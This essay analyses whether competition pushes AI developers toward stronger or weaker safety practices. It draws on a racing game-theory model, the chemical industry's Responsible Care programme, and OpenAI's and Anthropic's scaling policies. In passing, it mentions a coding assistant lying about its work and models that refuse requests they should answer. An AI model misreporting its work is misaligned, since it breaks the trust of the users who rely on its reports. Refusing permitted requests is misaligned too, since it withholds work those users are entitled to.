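Customers do reward some kinds of safety. *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and that once one developer finds a fix, its rivals face pressure to find one too. But the essay adds that this pressure does not get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. A company that buys a coding assistant will notice if the assistant lies about its work, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model would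 help a stranger make a biological weapon.

Some safeguards even drive customers away. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said most users cared about things like the quality of the model's code, while a vocal minority complained that it refused requests it should have answered. A developer can improve its product by reducing these mistaken refusals, but it may please the same customers by simply weakening its filters.

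In early 2026 Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company publicly stood up to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). Consumers can evidently reward a company for taking a stand. But the dispute was front-page news, unlike a developer's precautions against the theft of its model weights. A free download also may not bring in any revenue.

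Employees can see more of how an AI company operates than customers can. The blogger Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that being at the frontier lets Anthropic publish its practices and hire the best alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. If these researchers prefer careful employers, a careless rival will find it harder to recruit them. But the argument depends on Anthropic keeping up with its fastest competitors, which limits how much time it can spend on safety.

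The reward may also shrink as a practice spreads. The first developer to hire outside testers stands out from its rivals. Once every developer uses them, none gains customers by doing so, although one that stopped might lose some.

### Losing some customers or losing a market

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year and could adopt a safety practice for $50 million a year. If 3% of its business would go to a safer rival, it loses $30 million by refusing, so refusing is cheaper. Now suppose that a state accounting for 20% of its business bans sales by any developer that lacks the practice. Refusing would cost $200 million, and the developer adopts it. (All of these figures are invented.)

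A market with strict rules can therefore force a change that few customers care about, as California did with pig farming. A safety-minded AI company can set an example and lobby for a law, but it cannot force its rivals to change, because it cannot stop anyone from buying their models.

In the example, voluntary competition would be enough if the practice cost only $10 million. Voluntary competition should therefore spread cheap practices more readily than expensive ones, such as long delays or very strong security.

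### When safety slows a developer down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the opposite situation, in which cutting safety helps a team to win. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

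*score = capability − safety.*

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chooses 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. In a disaster, every team gets 0. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind which team succeeds, while those with an enmity of 1 find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

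If *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then two fully safe teams each have a 50% chance of winning. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing to a successful rival, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.005. But the team wins about half the time, and each win now carries a 1% chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about the same amount. The team gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay fully safe.

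With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs about 0.002 and still gains 0.005. Each team goes on cutting until its safety level is 0.4. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because some teams learn from it that they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking fewer precautions. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team also takes fewer precautions if the second is close behind. In the example, it takes full precautions only if it leads by at least 0.5, half the range of capability.

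These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If *µ* were 3 instead of 1, skill would matter more than risk-taking, and five teams that knew nobody's capability would all choose full safety. Lower enmity also reduces the danger, which is why Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between teams and merging projects. More teams do not always make things worse, because when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams makes a weak and reckless one less likely to win.

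In this model, safety always lowers a team's score, but a race to the top requires safety to raise it. Safety can have either effect within the same industry. Making a model more honest with its users may win customers, while an extra month of testing for biological weapons gives rivals a month to catch up. Amodei acknowledged this tension in the same interview, saying that he wanted safety testing to be fast and automatic without becoming less rigorous.

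The model also has a single winner and a single prize. Real developers release one AI system after another, so a company that causes an accident could lose later sales. The model also leaves out information about rivals' safety practices. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build, so publishing safety practices may help even if publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

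### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

The US chemical industry tried to raise its own standards in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's failures hurt careful companies too.

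The industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their toxic emissions. The researchers gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and then compared each plant with others of its kind:

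*relative emissions = the plant's actual emissions − the emissions expected for its size and industry.*

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they advised caution about saying that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

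Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members of the programme did not lead the improvement. After the programme began, non-members' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to non-members.

King and Lenox think membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen". Companies that would have responded to public pressure in different ways now all pointed to the same programme, and outsiders found it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones. The study has limits, since members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look worse. They may also have improved in ways the data didn't cover, such as preventing accidents.

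### Did outside certification help?

The industry soon changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative responded to the research by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to have independent auditors certify their management systems.

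Later studies found no clear benefit from this requirement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

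One likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its pollution, without requiring it to meet any particular emissions level. Similarly, an AI auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own framework and ran every test it promised, even if the developer had set its risk limits too high.

Outside scrutiny works better in some other settings. According to The Society Pages, Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that companies were more likely to cut toxic emissions when more of their competitors had environmental ratings. The effect depended on how competitive and how closely regulated the industry was. This is the closest evidence in this report for a race to the top among firms, and it involves ratings that let outsiders compare companies.

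The nuclear industry's safety institute had a different advantage because it could turn to the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case. King's Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, likewise concludes that successful programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action.

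AI safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care codes in that developers set their own thresholds and largely judge their own results. Laws such as SB 53 require the largest developers to publish and follow their frameworks, but nobody has an AI equivalent of the emissions data that let two professors discover that Responsible Care, a respected programme, wasn't working.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

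In a race to the top, a developer would keep its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without them, because it could then offer the safer product. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the opposite response, stating that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

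The reasoning appears to be that a safeguard achieves less when people can easily avoid it. If a rival's equally capable model answers every question about making nerve agents, anyone OpenAI's filter blocks can use that model instead. The filter would then prevent little harm while still annoying chemists who ask innocent questions. This argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, harder to obtain or likely to be withdrawn soon.

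Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the framework's critics. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued more broadly that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

The conditions make the clause more careful than a promise to match the least careful competitor. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and outsiders could easily confirm only the public acknowledgement. If every developer adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards while each remained safer than the reckless company. The clause shows that OpenAI did not expect customers to reward safeguards enough to rule out weakening them, but it does not show that OpenAI has weakened them.

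### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic originally promised more than OpenAI did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

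On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists. One contains the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do. The other contains more ambitious measures that it thinks the whole industry needs but says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, also sets out what the company will do in relation to competitors. It uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

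| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
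| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

In the first situation, Anthropic would resemble the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which takes full precautions only while it is far enough ahead. In the second and third, it would be responding to safer rivals as a race to the top predicts. Anthropic now promises least in the last situation, where a race to the bottom is most likely.

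Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It says that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Tests had also been less conclusive than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but those results don't prove that the risk is high. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Finally, some of the strongest protections may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

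In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the change to mean that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. If rivals followed Anthropic's example when it first published the RSP, they may also follow it in dropping this commitment.

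Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it also means the original pledge gave rivals and the public less assurance than many people had thought.

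Anthropic has added some ways for outsiders to check its work. Its policy requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and independent experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review. These rules could make it easier to reward or criticise the company for what it actually does, though Anthropic can change them.

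Anthropic's own experience fits this distinction between cheap and expensive practices. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse at what it calls reasonable cost, and some other companies have since built similar filters. It stepped back from promises that could become enormously expensive, even though it acknowledges that it has not yet had to choose between pausing and letting less careful rivals move ahead.

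Anthropic's promise to match safer competitors will be hard to apply because it requires strong evidence about every company with a comparable model. A single secretive developer could keep the promise from taking effect. A law that let inspectors into every laboratory could provide the evidence. Tegmark told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, now says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.
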